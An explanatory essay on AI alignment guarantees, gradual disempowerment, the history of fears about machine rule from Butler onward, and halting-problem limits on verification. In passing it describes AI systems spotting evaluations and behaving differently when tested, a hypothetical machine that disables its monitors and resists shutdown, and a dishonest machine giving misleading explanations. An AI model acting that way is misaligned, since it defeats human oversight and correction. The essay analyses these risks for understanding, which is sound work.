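# Can the alignment of advanced machines be guaranteed, and could people lose control gradually?

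## What it would mean to guarantee alignment, and to lose control gradually

AI alignment is the degree to which an artificial intelligence system does what people want. Researchers disagree about whether anyone could guarantee it for machines more capable than people, in the way that a programmer can prove that a sorting routine always sorts. A separate question, which the English writer Samuel Butler raised in a letter of 1863, is whether people could lose control of their affairs to machines little by little, with no battle and no date to mark the loss. Even machines that provably obey might not leave people in charge, so an answer to one question may not settle the other. Seeing why requires fairly strict definitions of alignment, guarantee, delegation and disempowerment.

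### Aligned with whom

The narrowest definition of alignment in wide use comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) calls a machine A aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". This is known as intent alignment. Carlsmith explains in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that the machine needs something like a hypothesis about what the person wants, such as apples or oranges, and has to act on it. It is not enough for the machine and the person both to happen to want apples.

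An intent-aligned machine can therefore be wrong. It may buy apples for someone who wanted oranges and still count as aligned. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) presents this as somewhat reassuring, because the machine's errors would be mistakes and not malice. The paper also raises a problem for guaranteeing alignment: nobody knows how to express "trying" in mathematics, and asking the machine what it is trying to do helps only if one already trusts its answers.

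Value alignment requires a machine to act on human values at large, not only on one person's instructions. Suppose a bank uses a machine to decide loan applications and wants customers who will pay late and run up charges. An intent-aligned machine will find those customers, which makes it well aligned with the bank but badly aligned with the borrowers. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) gives two general reasons why following a user's intent is not enough. Some users mean harm, and blindly obeying users who mean no harm can still hurt other people as a by-product. Gabriel, in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), adds that the operator may not have foreseen the situation, in which case there is no intention to follow. In a later paper with Ghazavi, *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), he describes "social value alignment", under which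 machines embody principles that the people whose lives they affect would widely endorse.

A whole society can also be aligned, to the degree that its economy, state and culture together give people in general what they want. Each machine in a society may do what its owner wants while the society does a poor job of giving people what they want, just as competent drivers can still end up in a traffic jam. A claim that AI is aligned therefore means very little unless the speaker specifies which machine or society they mean, and whose wants count.

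### Four grades of assurance

In the strict sense, a guarantee is a proof that a stated property holds under stated assumptions. Even very good evidence that the property probably holds is not a guarantee in this sense. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues use the word more loosely in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They include formal proofs, proven bounds on the probability of harm, and even estimates that only approach a true bound as computing time grows, but not confidence based on tests alone.

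The loan machine can illustrate the grades. We treat it as a function $f$ that takes numbers describing an applicant (income, debts, missed payments) and returns a risk score. The bank lends if the score is low enough.

The strongest assurance is a proof that covers every input. Regulators of credit scoring require that a risk score never fall when a risk factor rises: of two applicants who differ only in that one has missed an extra payment, that one must not look safer. *Monotonic Neural Additive Models* (2022) gives the formal version. Write $r$ for the risk factors and $o$ for everything else about the applicant. The machine is monotonic if

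$$f(r, o) \le f(r', o) \quad \text{whenever } r \le r'.$$

A solver can settle this for whole ranges of inputs without trying each input. According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), the check is exactly as hard as certifying a network's robustness, so the same solvers work, though the problem becomes much harder for networks built from smooth sigmoid functions. *Fairify* (2022) checks a related property, that two applicants who deserve the same treatment get the same decision. The tool runs two copies of the network side by side, limits each input to a range that experts supply, and returns either a certificate or a pair of applicants for whom the network breaks the rule.

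Proofs like these cover the numbers that go into the machine and come out of it, but not what happens to the borrower afterwards. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that to prove something about that, a verifier also needs a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the machine's outputs affect the world. The result is a proof under stated assumptions about the world. Suppose the bank wants to promise that repayments will never take more than 40% of any borrower's income. It programs the machine to approve only loans whose fixed repayments come to at most 30% of present income, and it assumes that no borrower's income will fall by more than a quarter. Since 0.30 / 0.75 = 0.40, the promise then holds for every borrower. If a recession halves someone's income, repayments can take 60% of it, even though the proof is still valid. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research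 Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification as giving a "100% guarantee given specified assumptions", and in this example nearly all the risk is that the assumptions are wrong.

People are rarely certain of their assumptions, which is one reason to settle for a bound on the probability of failure. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case in which the world model goes wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step. A property proved for $n$ steps then holds in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. If the bank's model has at most one chance in a thousand of going wrong each month, the bound over a thirty-year mortgage is $0.999^{360}$, or about 70%. Redundancy can reduce the probability of failure. Two checks for forged payslips that each miss at most one forgery in a hundred will together miss at most one in ten thousand if they are independent, meaning that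 a forgery that fools one is no more likely to fool the other. *Provable Fairness for Neural Network Models using Formal Verification* (2022) presents a method for computing probabilities of this sort directly for a network. The method divides the possible inputs into regions where the network makes the same decision, works out how likely an applicant is to fall in each region, and adds up the results. It needs no test data, but someone must specify how applicants are distributed.

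The weakest grade is confidence from tests. Suppose the bank runs 10,000 old applications through the machine and finds no bad decisions. If the true failure rate were one in 10,000, this would still happen 37% of the time, and at the customary 95% confidence the test rules out only rates above roughly three in 10,000. Even that holds only if future applicants resemble past ones, and they may not once brokers learn what gets an application approved. Dalrymple and colleagues have a similar worry about a self-driving car that has driven a million miles safely, since other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them. They also note that OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months before releasing it, and users got around its safeguards within a day.

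General-purpose models pose another problem, which a loan network is too simple to have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and published in February 2026, finds that models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests. A model that can tell a test from real use can behave differently in each, so a run of tests without failures is weaker evidence about real use than the arithmetic suggests.

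Developers can combine several grades of assurance in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system poses an acceptably low risk. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, conclude that quantitative and formal methods cannot yet give strong assurance about the behaviour of frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose models. The loan machine is an easy case compared with these systems. Casper and Mindermann hold that systems are hardest to control when they combine autonomy, generality and intelligence, and that it is easy to control a system like AlphaFold, which is excellent at predicting the shapes of proteins but does nothing else.

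The loan machine is also an easy case because nobody has tried to prove it aligned. A predatory bank can still use a perfectly monotonic score. Dalrymple and colleagues place safety specifications on a scale from 0 to 7. Hand-written rules for limited properties, such as monotonicity, are at level 3. Level 7 would encode everything that humans might want in every context, and a full guarantee of value alignment would need something close to that.

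### Losing control at once, and by degrees

According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), early writing on AI safety mostly treated loss of control as a threshold, where a sufficiently capable system either remains under human control or does not. A decisive takeover fits this view, since people would lose control in one short event that an observer could identify and date.

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, loss of control means that nobody controls some general-purpose AI any longer, whether a single system or several, and that getting control back would be "either extremely costly or impossible". The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) instead referred to "no clear path to regaining control". The newer wording separates reversible from irreversible losses, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole scheme for emergency response on that distinction.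 The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose models sets a lower bar. As *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes it, the risk is that humans lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and this wording does not require the loss to last.

Gradual disempowerment is a lasting loss of human influence over society through many small steps, none of them decisive. In a hypothetical bank, clerks at first review every decision the loan machine makes, later only the refusals, and eventually none. The bank stops training clerks, its rivals do the same, and the regulator buys a machine to inspect the banks' machines. Each step saves money, and a sensible manager could defend it.

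The Report's definition fits this story poorly. A footnote in the 2026 edition limits its section on loss of control to "active" scenarios and sets aside "passive" ones, in which people rely so heavily on AI for decisions that they gradually lose control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, likewise leave disempowerment out of their classification of loss of control because they consider it too uncertain. But the Institute for Security and Technology, in *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026), expects loss of control to emerge gradually more often than suddenly.

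A definition that starts from people covers gradual loss of control better. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Under this definition, enough disruption can cause people to lose control even if no machine gains it. Control also varies by person or group and by level. The bank's directors may still get what they want when its borrowers no longer can, and a borrower with no say over her mortgage may still have an effective vote. If a few people hold most of the influence while the rest lose theirs, that is power concentration rather than the disempowerment of everyone.

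### When delegation becomes disempowerment

People routinely delegate decisions to doctors, pilots and software. Delegation is a transfer of decisions that people can withdraw. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that even extensive delegation is not disempowerment while people keep effective decision rights, a replacement for the machine, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Permanent disempowerment requires that people lose both meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and every realistic means of restoring it.

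For the bank, then, the number of loans the machine decides matters less than what would happen if the directors wanted to stop using it. If they could rehire clerks within a few months at a tolerable cost, they have delegated. But if nobody alive knows how to judge a loan, the records make sense only to other machines, and any bank that switches back fails, the directors would still have the legal right to switch the machine off but would have very little use for it.

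This definition sets a high standard of evidence. Sienicki and Sienicki separate the influence people have now from the probability that they will keep or regain it. Neither low influence today nor a failure to recover by a particular date proves that the loss is permanent. Anyone who claims permanence has to explain why people would remain unable to regain influence. The process need not begin with a disaster or make people poor. In relative disempowerment people stay well off but have less influence, while in absolute disempowerment they can no longer secure even basic needs.

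### Why neither answer settles the other

In the table below, "alignment guaranteed" means there is a proof that each machine does what its owner wants, and "control" means the influence people in general have over their society. The examples are imaginary except the one at the lower left, which describes ordinary office life in 2026.

| | People keep control | People lose control |
|---|---|---|
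| **Alignment guaranteed** | Banks use loan machines that provably follow their instructions. Trained clerks and a working regulator can take over within weeks. | Every firm and ministry runs a provably obedient machine. Competition removes people from one task after another until nobody can afford to bring them back. |
| **Alignment not guaranteed** | An office uses a chatbot about which nobody can prove anything. Staff check its work and can cancel the subscription. | A machine that passed all its tests pursues a different goal, disables its monitors and resists every attempt to shut it down. |

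A guarantee of alignment can also fail to protect people from ordinary malfunctions. Stix and colleagues argue that even if someone solved the alignment problem, malfunctions could still cause a loss of control once societies had given AI systems enough access and authority.

Whether the contentious upper-right cell is possible depends on which kind of alignment the proof covers. A machine that provably acted on the values of people at large would presumably refuse to help disempower them, at least if those people value having a say. That guarantee might rule out the cell, but it would take a specification near level 7. A proof of intent alignment is a more modest aim and would not rule it out, because machines that each do what their owner wants can together take influence away from everybody.

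## Warnings of gradual rule by machines, from Samuel Butler to Bill Joy

The idea that useful machines could end up in charge without ever rebelling is much older than the computer. Samuel Butler, then a young sheep farmer in New Zealand, described it in a letter that the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* printed on 13 June 1863 under the signature "Cellarius". He had been delighted by Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, published less than four years earlier, and applied its ideas to steam engines.

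### The argument of 1863

Butler, in *Darwin Among the Machines*, treats machinery as a new kingdom of life that descends from the lever, much as animals descend from simpler creatures. He asks what will succeed man as ruler of the earth, and answers that people are building it themselves. The letter is short and playful and Butler does not number his steps, but the reasoning runs roughly like this:

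1. Machines improve much faster than plants, animals or people do.
2. Machines cannot feed, repair or reproduce themselves, so people do it for them, and more people spend their lives on this work every day.
3. Each improvement is in somebody's interest, so somebody makes it.
4. As people come to depend on machines, they lose the power to get rid of them.
5. Machines will therefore come to hold "the real supremacy over the world", and they will not have to fight for it.

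Butler compares the lever with the *Great Eastern*, the largest steamship of his day, to show how fast machines have improved. He gives the least space to the claim that each step benefits someone. He says that usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for animals, and that people would like nothing better than to see two steam engines breed.

Butler's remedy is "war to the death", in which people destroy every machine and go back to the primeval condition of the race. If anyone objects that this is impossible, he replies that the objection proves the servitude has already begun. This reply is clever but slightly unfair, because someone might refuse to destroy the looms after weighing the matter and deciding that she prefers cheap cloth.

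Butler also predicts in the letter that the machines will be kind. People will be to them what horses and dogs are to people, and will probably be better off tame than they were wild. He reasons that the machines will need human midwives, nurses and undertakers, so they will look after their servants as a farmer looks after his stock. In modern terms, this is relative disempowerment. But the kindness lasts only as long as the machines need people. Butler thinks machines might one day reproduce without human help, because people would find that convenient, though he expects this to be a long way off.

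### Machines as extra limbs

Two years later Butler, by then back in England, argued the opposite in "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly, "drunken night thoughts"), printed in *The Press* on 29 July 1865 and reprinted in *Canterbury Pieces* (1914). Without admitting that he was the earlier correspondent, he calls it a mistake to "animalise" machines and expect them to triumph over mankind. He sees machines as limbs that people have added to their own bodies, beginning with a stick that some clever ape learned to carry. A Victorian gentleman has an umbrella, a watch and a pocket-book that holds part of his memory, and he shares the railway train, which Butler describes as a giant foot that five hundred people can own at once.

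If machines are human limbs, as the essay claims, the first premise of the 1863 argument is no cause for alarm. When trains get faster, people get faster, and there is no rival race for them to fall behind. The 1863 letter had spoken only of "us" and "them", as if all people would rise or sink together, but Butler now notices that mechanical limbs cost money. A rich man can sail from New Zealand to England whenever he likes and a poor man cannot, so Butler concludes that the Rothschilds are the most astonishing organisms the world has yet seen. He means it as a joke, but it is also an early description of how machinery can concentrate power.

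Butler put both views into his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), and he recalled in a later preface that the letter was the first part of the book he wrote. The narrator visits a country whose people destroyed most of their machinery some five hundred years earlier. In the chapters called "The Book of the Machines", he translates the treatise that persuaded them to do it. After a civil war, the winning side abolished everything invented in the previous 271 years. The Erewhonians had agreed on this figure after a long argument about whether to spare a mangle that was popular with washerwomen.

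The treatise strengthens the argument. Its author answers the objection that machines cannot reproduce by pointing out that red clover cannot reproduce without the bumblebee, yet nobody says that clover has no reproductive system. He also says people keep improving machines that may enslave them because those who build better ones grow rich, while those who neglect machines or make do with inferior ones suffer. The letter hardly mentions this competition. To show how much people depend on machines, he estimates that they would be extinct in six weeks if they lost every tool and rag of clothing at once.

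Butler expects no struggle, because the change will come too gradually to offend people's sense of what is due to them at any point. He says people might become a sort of parasite on the machines, an "affectionate machine-tickling aphid". *A Prophet Among the Machines* (1935), the *Evening Post*'s editorial for Butler's centenary, quotes the phrase.

A rival Erewhonian writer replies with the view from "Lucubratio Ebria". He says that a man digging with a spade has lengthened his forearm. He loses the debate. Though he defends the machines, even he worries that people with too many artificial limbs will let their natural ones waste away, until little is left of a person but a soul and some mechanism.

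In a letter to Darwin of 11 May 1872, Samuel Butler called the theory that machines would supplant mankind "obviously absurd" and said he had first worked it out "for mere fun". He had put it into *Erewhon* to show how easily a little ingenuity can make an absurd proposition plausible. His concealed target was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), in which the theologian Joseph Butler defended Christianity by comparing it with the workings of nature.

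Butler had a motive for playing the idea down, since he was apologising to Darwin, whom he admired, after some critics had taken the chapters as mockery of him. But he had already rejected the theory in print seven years earlier, when he had no such motive. He did return to it in 1865, when he rewrote the 1863 letter at greater length for another paper. The idea of machines as limbs seems to have mattered more to him. In the later preface, he traces his theory in *Life and Habit* (1877) back to it, and calls that theory "quite sound". So he probably did not believe that machines would rule. His argument could still be better than he thought, but his letter to Darwin suggests looking for a fault in the analogy.

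### Machines that think, and people who react too slowly

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, made the same prediction without the satire. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio programme, he supposed that people had built machines that think. These machines would not die and could improve their thinking by talking to each other, so they would soon surpass their makers. He said we should expect them to take control at some stage, in the way *Erewhon* describes. He also expected resistance from intellectuals, who would fear for their jobs. Turing's machines could think, unlike steam engines, but he said very little about how they would gain control. In his account they do so because they are cleverer than people, which might happen even if people did not depend on them.

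Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), worked out the problem in more detail. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) complains that the public dismisses Butler because it believes that a machine can produce only what people put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change its course. He concedes that Butler's machines were less dangerous because they supplied only power, while newer ones also did some thinking. IBM, for example, had a checkers (draughts) program that learned from its games and, after ten to twenty hours of play, could beat the man who programmed it.

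Wiener's first worry is speed. Perhaps people can understand everything a machine does if they study it long enough, but by then the machine may have finished. A driver who brakes too late hits the wall even if his brakes are excellent. Wiener compares the situation to ataxia, a condition in which a patient with healthy muscles falls over because his nerves don't carry signals about his body's position. Similarly, a working off switch doesn't help an owner who doesn't know he should press it.

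His second worry is that a machine may be given the wrong purpose. In one of his examples, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output and is bankrupted by unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A military machine that learns from war games may pursue a win on points even if the country is lost, when the rules of the game do not match what the country wants. He warns that people who cannot interfere in time had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". AI researchers still quote this sentence as a statement of the alignment problem.

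Neither example is gradual in Butler's sense, because a bankrupt factory owner knows that something has gone wrong. Wiener adds that the same trouble arises whenever two controllers work on very different time scales, whichever of them is faster. He says that fifty years in the history of science are like a day in one person's life, so a scientist sees only a small part of the process to which he contributes. People may be both too slow to stop a machine in time and too short-lived to notice a trend. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with *U.S. News & World Report*, Wiener attributes the danger to "intellectual laziness", which implies that people could avoid it by paying attention.

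Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, replied in *Science* a few months later. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will (reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). Its apparent intentions, he argued, are the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer laid down. This is a good answer to Butler's kingdom of mechanical animals, but I think it doesn't answer Wiener's case, because the bottle factory has no will either and keeps making bottles because its owner instructed it to.

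### Technology that nobody directs

Butler, Turing and Wiener wrote about recognisable machines gaining control. Two later writers argued that technology can escape human direction even when nothing else takes control. Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist, made this case in a 1954 book published in English as *The Technological Society*. By "technique" he meant every method that people adopt for its efficiency, including bookkeeping, advertising and public administration as well as engines. Ellul argued that once people can measure that one method beats the rest, they no longer really choose it, because anyone who chooses differently falls behind. In his account, technique then grows through countless small improvements by people who never see the whole.

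The American political theorist Langdon Winner, in *Autonomous Technology* (1977), described "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their goals to suit the means they have. Suppose a bank has a loan machine that predicts missed payments and nothing else. Its managers may come to think of avoiding missed payments as the whole purpose of lending, and forget that they once wanted to help new businesses start. The machine works exactly as they asked, and unlike the owner of the bottle factory, they will never complain, because they no longer care about helping those businesses.

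Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, brought the worry to a much wider public. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) recalls being troubled by a passage in Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* before he learned that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber. Kaczynski's bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy calls Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but admits that he saw some merit in the passage's reasoning.

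Kaczynski supposes that machines can do everything better than people, and considers two cases. In one, the machines make all the decisions. People would let machines decide more and more because the results were better, until the decisions that kept society running were too complex for people to make. Turning the machines off "would amount to suicide". He does not think that people would deliberately hand over power or that the machines would seize it. In the other case, a small elite keeps control and no longer needs anybody else's work. It might exterminate the rest of humanity, or look after them and give them hobbies, which would reduce them to domestic animals, a comparison Butler had offered as a comfort.

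Kaczynski's first case addresses a weakness in Butler's argument, which is that people can depend on something without being ruled by it. People would starve without wheat, but wheat does not make decisions for them, and neither does a steam engine. Kaczynski's machines do make decisions, which people can neither check nor do without. That comes close to what Sienicki and Sienicki call permanent disempowerment.

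Joy was more afraid of sudden disasters, such as a self-replicating robot or organism that one person could release. Still, he observes that "small, individually sensible advances" can add up to great danger. He also quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected robot industries in a completely free market to bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could not afford to live, though governments could hold this off for a long while by taxing the robots. When Joy took his worries to the computer designer Danny Hillis, Hillis told him that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them, which is the outcome feared in the Erewhonian treatise.

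### What industrial history bears out

Machines have improved faster than human bodies since 1863, but it is much harder to say which machines will improve. *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001), a reply to Joy, collects failed forecasts that extended a trend. One, from a 1945 book, was that nuclear-powered cars could be made without great difficulty and would replace America's 30 million existing cars within a few years. In 1974, experts still expected the United States to have about 4,000 nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but it ended up with around 100. Butler was also wrong to suggest that watches might drive clocks to extinction. But doubters can be wrong too. Brown and Duguid listed natural language processing among the technologies that are always just around the corner, but hundreds of millions of people now type ordinary sentences to chatbots.

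Butler was wrong in the long run that ever more people would spend their lives tending machines, though the claim looked reasonable in the age of stokers and mill hands. Later machines needed fewer attendants for the same output, manufacturing's share of employment in rich countries has fallen for decades, and people there work far shorter weeks than they did in 1863. The *Evening Post*'s editorial writer thought the Depression had fulfilled the prophecy, since machines had made civilisation rich while millions were in want and producers were destroying their goods. But the unemployed of 1935 had nobody to hire them, which is hardly slavery to machines, and employment later recovered while machinery kept spreading. The Depression is better evidence for Ellul's and Winner's view that a society can fail to direct its own productive power.

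Butler thought that machines would look after people because they needed human servants, so his mistake about that need is not very reassuring. Every machine that runs without an attendant weakens that reason for kind treatment. His own example of the horse turned out badly, because farmers stopped breeding most workhorses once they had tractors.

Each step usually benefits someone, but Butler's letter leaves out the people it harms. Power looms enriched mill owners and ruined hand-loom weavers. Some steps also lack a sound reason. Brown and Duguid say that many countries adopted nuclear power mainly because their neighbours had. A technology that benefits one party may also fail to spread, because the people it harms can resist. Aventis CropScience earned less than $1 million from licensing StarLink, a genetically engineered maize, then faced costs of hundreds of millions when the maize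 turned up where buyers did not want it.

Brown and Duguid quote a supporter of engineered food who had concluded that it was "dead", but American farmers went on to plant engineered varieties on most of their maize and soybean land. Farmers in the European Union plant them on very little of theirs. The technology was the same on both continents, so Brown and Duguid were right that society helps decide what becomes of an invention, even if the protests of 2001 were a poor guide to the outcome.

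The claim that people cannot give up machines they depend on is true of machinery as a whole. Abolishing it today would cause mass starvation, and Butler's remedy would have been a catastrophe even in 1863. But people give up particular machines fairly often when something else can do the job. Airlines retired Concorde in 2003 and went back to slower aircraft, and Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023. Butler allowed no exceptions, so he overlooked that people ordinarily keep control of a machine by replacing it with a different one.

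That kind of control is limited. A bank that dislikes its loan machine can buy another from a rival supplier, and may keep doing so long after it has lost the ability to go back to human clerks.

### Who does the selecting

Natural selection works without anyone choosing. Creatures vary, the better suited ones leave more offspring, and the offspring inherit what made their parents successful. Machine designs also vary and the successful ones get copied, but people choose which ones to copy and usually know what they want from them. Butler was aware of this difference. In a footnote, he describes the small knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe, a remnant of the flat base that once kept the hot bowl off the table. He says such remnants are rarer in machines than in animals because human selection acts more promptly than natural selection.

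Machines are therefore better compared to dogs that people have bred. Breeders wanted friendly animals and got them. Likewise, a type of engine that regularly failed to do what its owners wanted would not sell, and nothing about the selection of steam engines favoured a wish to rule. This removes the most dramatic part of Butler's theory, in which machines are a rival race with interests of their own.

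People can drift into dependence on machines even though each buyer chooses a machine for his own purposes, because nobody chooses the total. A mill owner in 1863 who turned down the steam engine would have lost his customers to competitors without preserving human independence. Brown and Duguid answer that people also act through courts, governments, professional bodies and protest movements, which have redirected powerful technologies before. Brown and Duguid do not claim that these guarantee a secure future. Their examples involve harms that people could see and chose to fight, whereas in Butler's story no single step does enough harm to provoke a fight.

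The comparison with dogs also holds only while people do the breeding. Butler thought people might eventually give machines the means to reproduce on their own, simply because it would be useful. Researchers now model what selection among machines would favour if people stopped choosing.

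## The view that alignment cannot be proved for general machines

Arthur Samuel replied to Wiener that a machine's apparent intentions follow from rules its programmer laid down. He may have been right, but Turing had proved in 1936 that nobody can always work out what a set of rules will lead to. Several researchers have since argued from Turing's result that nobody will ever be able to guarantee the alignment of a sufficiently general machine.

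### Programs that may never stop

Some programs finish and others run for ever. It's easy to see that a program that counts to ten will finish, and that one that keeps adding 1 to a number, with no instruction to stop, won't. Other cases are much harder. Since 1742 mathematicians have suspected that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, as 8 is the sum of 3 and 5. A few lines of code can test 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stop at the first exception. Nobody knows whether this program would ever stop, because nobody knows whether an exception exists. Running it may not settle the question, because a program that is still going after a year might stop tomorrow or never.

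The halting problem is to write one program that answers every question of this kind. Call it $H$. Given the text of any program $P$ and any input $x$, $H$ must always finish, and must correctly return either "stops" or "runs for ever". The modern version of Turing's proof supposes that someone has written $H$, and uses it to build a troublesome program $D$:

1. $D$ takes the text of a program $P$ as its input.
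2. $D$ uses $H$ to find out whether $P$ would stop if it received its own text as input.
3. If $H$ returns "stops", $D$ goes into an endless loop. If $H$ returns "runs for ever", $D$ stops at once.

When $D$ runs on its own text, it loops for ever if $H$ returns "stops", and stops if $H$ returns "runs for ever". $H$ is wrong about $D$ in both cases, so no program can be right about every program. The proof assumes nothing about how $H$ works or how fast it is, so a better computer or a cleverer programmer would not help.

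### Why there is no perfect harm checker

Suppose a regulator wants a checker that takes any program and any input, and correctly returns "harmful" or "harmless". Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which they published in a journal in 2021, call this the harming problem and prove that no program can solve it. A toy program is enough to see why. Take any program $P$ and any input $x$, and write:

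```
toy program:
    1. run P on x, sealed off from everything else
    2. delete the bank's records
```

Assume that running $P$ in a sealed-off part of the computer harms nobody. If $P$ stops on $x$, the toy program goes on to its second line and deletes the records, but if $P$ runs for ever, it never reaches that line. The toy program is therefore harmful exactly when $P$ stops on $x$.

Anyone with a perfect harm checker could solve the halting problem. To find out whether a program stops, they would put it on the first line of the toy program and run the checker on the result. If that first line searched for an exception to the conjecture about primes, the checker would have to settle a question that mathematicians have failed to answer for nearly three centuries. Since no program solves the halting problem, no program is a perfect harm checker. The argument works for any definition of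 harm, because a programmer can put any act that meets the definition on the second line.

Alfonseca and his co-authors conclude that strict containment of a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than the most gifted people, is impossible in principle. The checker must not cause harm itself, so it would have to simulate the machine's behavior in isolation. They assume that the machine could run any program that any computer can run, on input as complex as the state of the world. The toy program is less contrived under this assumption than it looks, because an assistant that writes and runs code for its users executes more or less arbitrary computations and then acts on the results.

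### Rice's theorem and Gödel's theorem

In 1953 the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from stopping to nearly everything else a program might do. He proved that for any semantic and non-trivial property, no algorithm can correctly tell for every program whether the program has it. A property is semantic if it depends only on which outputs the program gives for which inputs, not on its code. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others do not.

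The proof is a small variation on the toy program. Suppose the property is "answers every loan application, and never approves repayments above 30% of income", and $G$ is a loan machine that has it. For any $P$ and $x$, the proof builds a new machine that first runs $P$ on $x$ and, once that finishes, passes the application to $G$. If $P$ stops, the new machine gives the same answers as $G$ and so has the property. If $P$ runs forever, the new machine never answers and so lacks the property. A checker for the property would therefore reveal whether $P$ stops on $x$, which would again solve the halting problem. Some properties, such as "never deletes the records", hold even for a machine that never does anything. For those, the proof runs a machine that lacks the property after $P$, as the toy program does.

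The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text. A computer can easily check whether a program has fewer than a hundred lines or contains a delete command. But alignment concerns what a machine does, and programs with different text can do the same harm. The theorem still applies if a little harm is tolerated, because "causes harm on fewer than 1% of inputs" is also a semantic and non-trivial property. *The Alignment Trap* (2025), an unreviewed preprint, claims more generally that impossibility results for perfect safety also hold for safety with a small margin of error.

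Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931 limits proofs in a similar way. It shows that any consistent system of axioms and rules that can express ordinary arithmetic, and whose proofs a computer can check, contains statements that can be neither proved nor disproved within it.

The toy program gives an example that concerns safety. Suppose a proof system never proves anything false and contains a proof of harmlessness for every toy program that is in fact harmless. Then anyone could solve the halting problem by running $P$ while searching through all possible proofs, shortest first, for one that the toy program is harmless. Either the run would end because $P$ stops, or the search would find a proof because $P$ never does. Since no method can solve the halting problem, some toy programs must be harmless without the system containing a proof of it. Stronger axioms would cover some of these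 programs but would always miss others.

### The case that no guarantee is possible

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy is a leading advocate of applying these theorems to AI. In *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), Brcic and Yampolskiy collect several dozen impossibility results from logic, physics, economics and machine learning, and conclude that the limits of deduction rule out 100% guarantees of security. Two of the results follow from Rice's theorem: people cannot verify the behaviour of intelligent agents in general, and cannot reliably recognise in advance that a superintelligence intends harm.

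The survey is most persuasive about attempts to get around the limits. Someone who cannot verify a decision might ask the machine to explain it. A full record of the computation would be too long for a person to follow, and many shorter explanations fit the same decision. A dishonest machine can pick one that sounds harmless, and it can do this better the more it knows about the person checking it. A machine that refused someone a loan because of her neighbourhood could truthfully mention her modest income. Brcic and Yampolskiy only sketch a proof of this, but the problem is familiar from human institutions.

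In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, a peer-reviewed paper in *PNAS Nexus*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) argue that a machine simple enough to avoid the theorems would not be generally intelligent. They presume that general intelligence requires the ability to carry out any computation, and on their view this ability also makes a machine impossible to verify. Their *Supplementary Information of Neurodivergent Influenceability in Agentic AI* gives the example of Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no general multiplication. An algorithm can settle every statement in it, but a machine limited to such reasoning could hardly be generally intelligent.

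Yampolskiy's boldest claim is that humanity cannot both stay safely in control and benefit from a superior intelligence. Brcic and Yampolskiy acknowledge in their survey that little of this has been proved. They describe the proof as holding "under degenerate conditions", which involve paradoxical orders. For example, a machine ordered to disobey will disobey whether or not it follows the order. The proof covers only explicit control, where a machine takes every order literally, and leaves out machines that use common sense or try to work out what the person wants. Brcic and Yampolskiy also observe that the same proof would show that nobody can control another person, or even themselves. People evidently do control themselves to a useful degree, so the proof cannot be about the sort of control that matters.

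The argument from Rice's theorem does not have this defect, since the theorem is true and its conditions are clear, but the argument's scope is limited. Yampolskiy himself says in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that Alfonseca's proof succeeds "only for arbitrary programs".

### All programs and one program

Rice's theorem rules out a single checker that is right about every program. But a developer who wants to release one machine needs only a proof about that machine, which the theorem does not rule out. For example, it is easy to prove that a program that counts to ten halts, even though no checker can decide halting for every program.

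Proofs can be just as easy for complicated programs. Suppose a loan machine carries out a long and obscure calculation, and its last instruction refuses the loan if repayments would exceed 30% of income. As long as the calculation cannot alter or skip that instruction, the machine will never approve a loan that breaks the rule. The proof covers every applicant and requires no understanding of the calculation.

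The theorem also allows a sound verifier, a checker that never approves an unsafe program but may reject safe ones. A very crude verifier for the halting problem approves only programs without loops or other repetition. It never approves a program that runs forever, but it also rejects some that halt, such as one that uses a loop to count to ten. Programmers can tolerate false rejections if they can rewrite a program until it passes. Better still, they can write the program and its proof together, as engineers already do for a few compilers and operating-system kernels.

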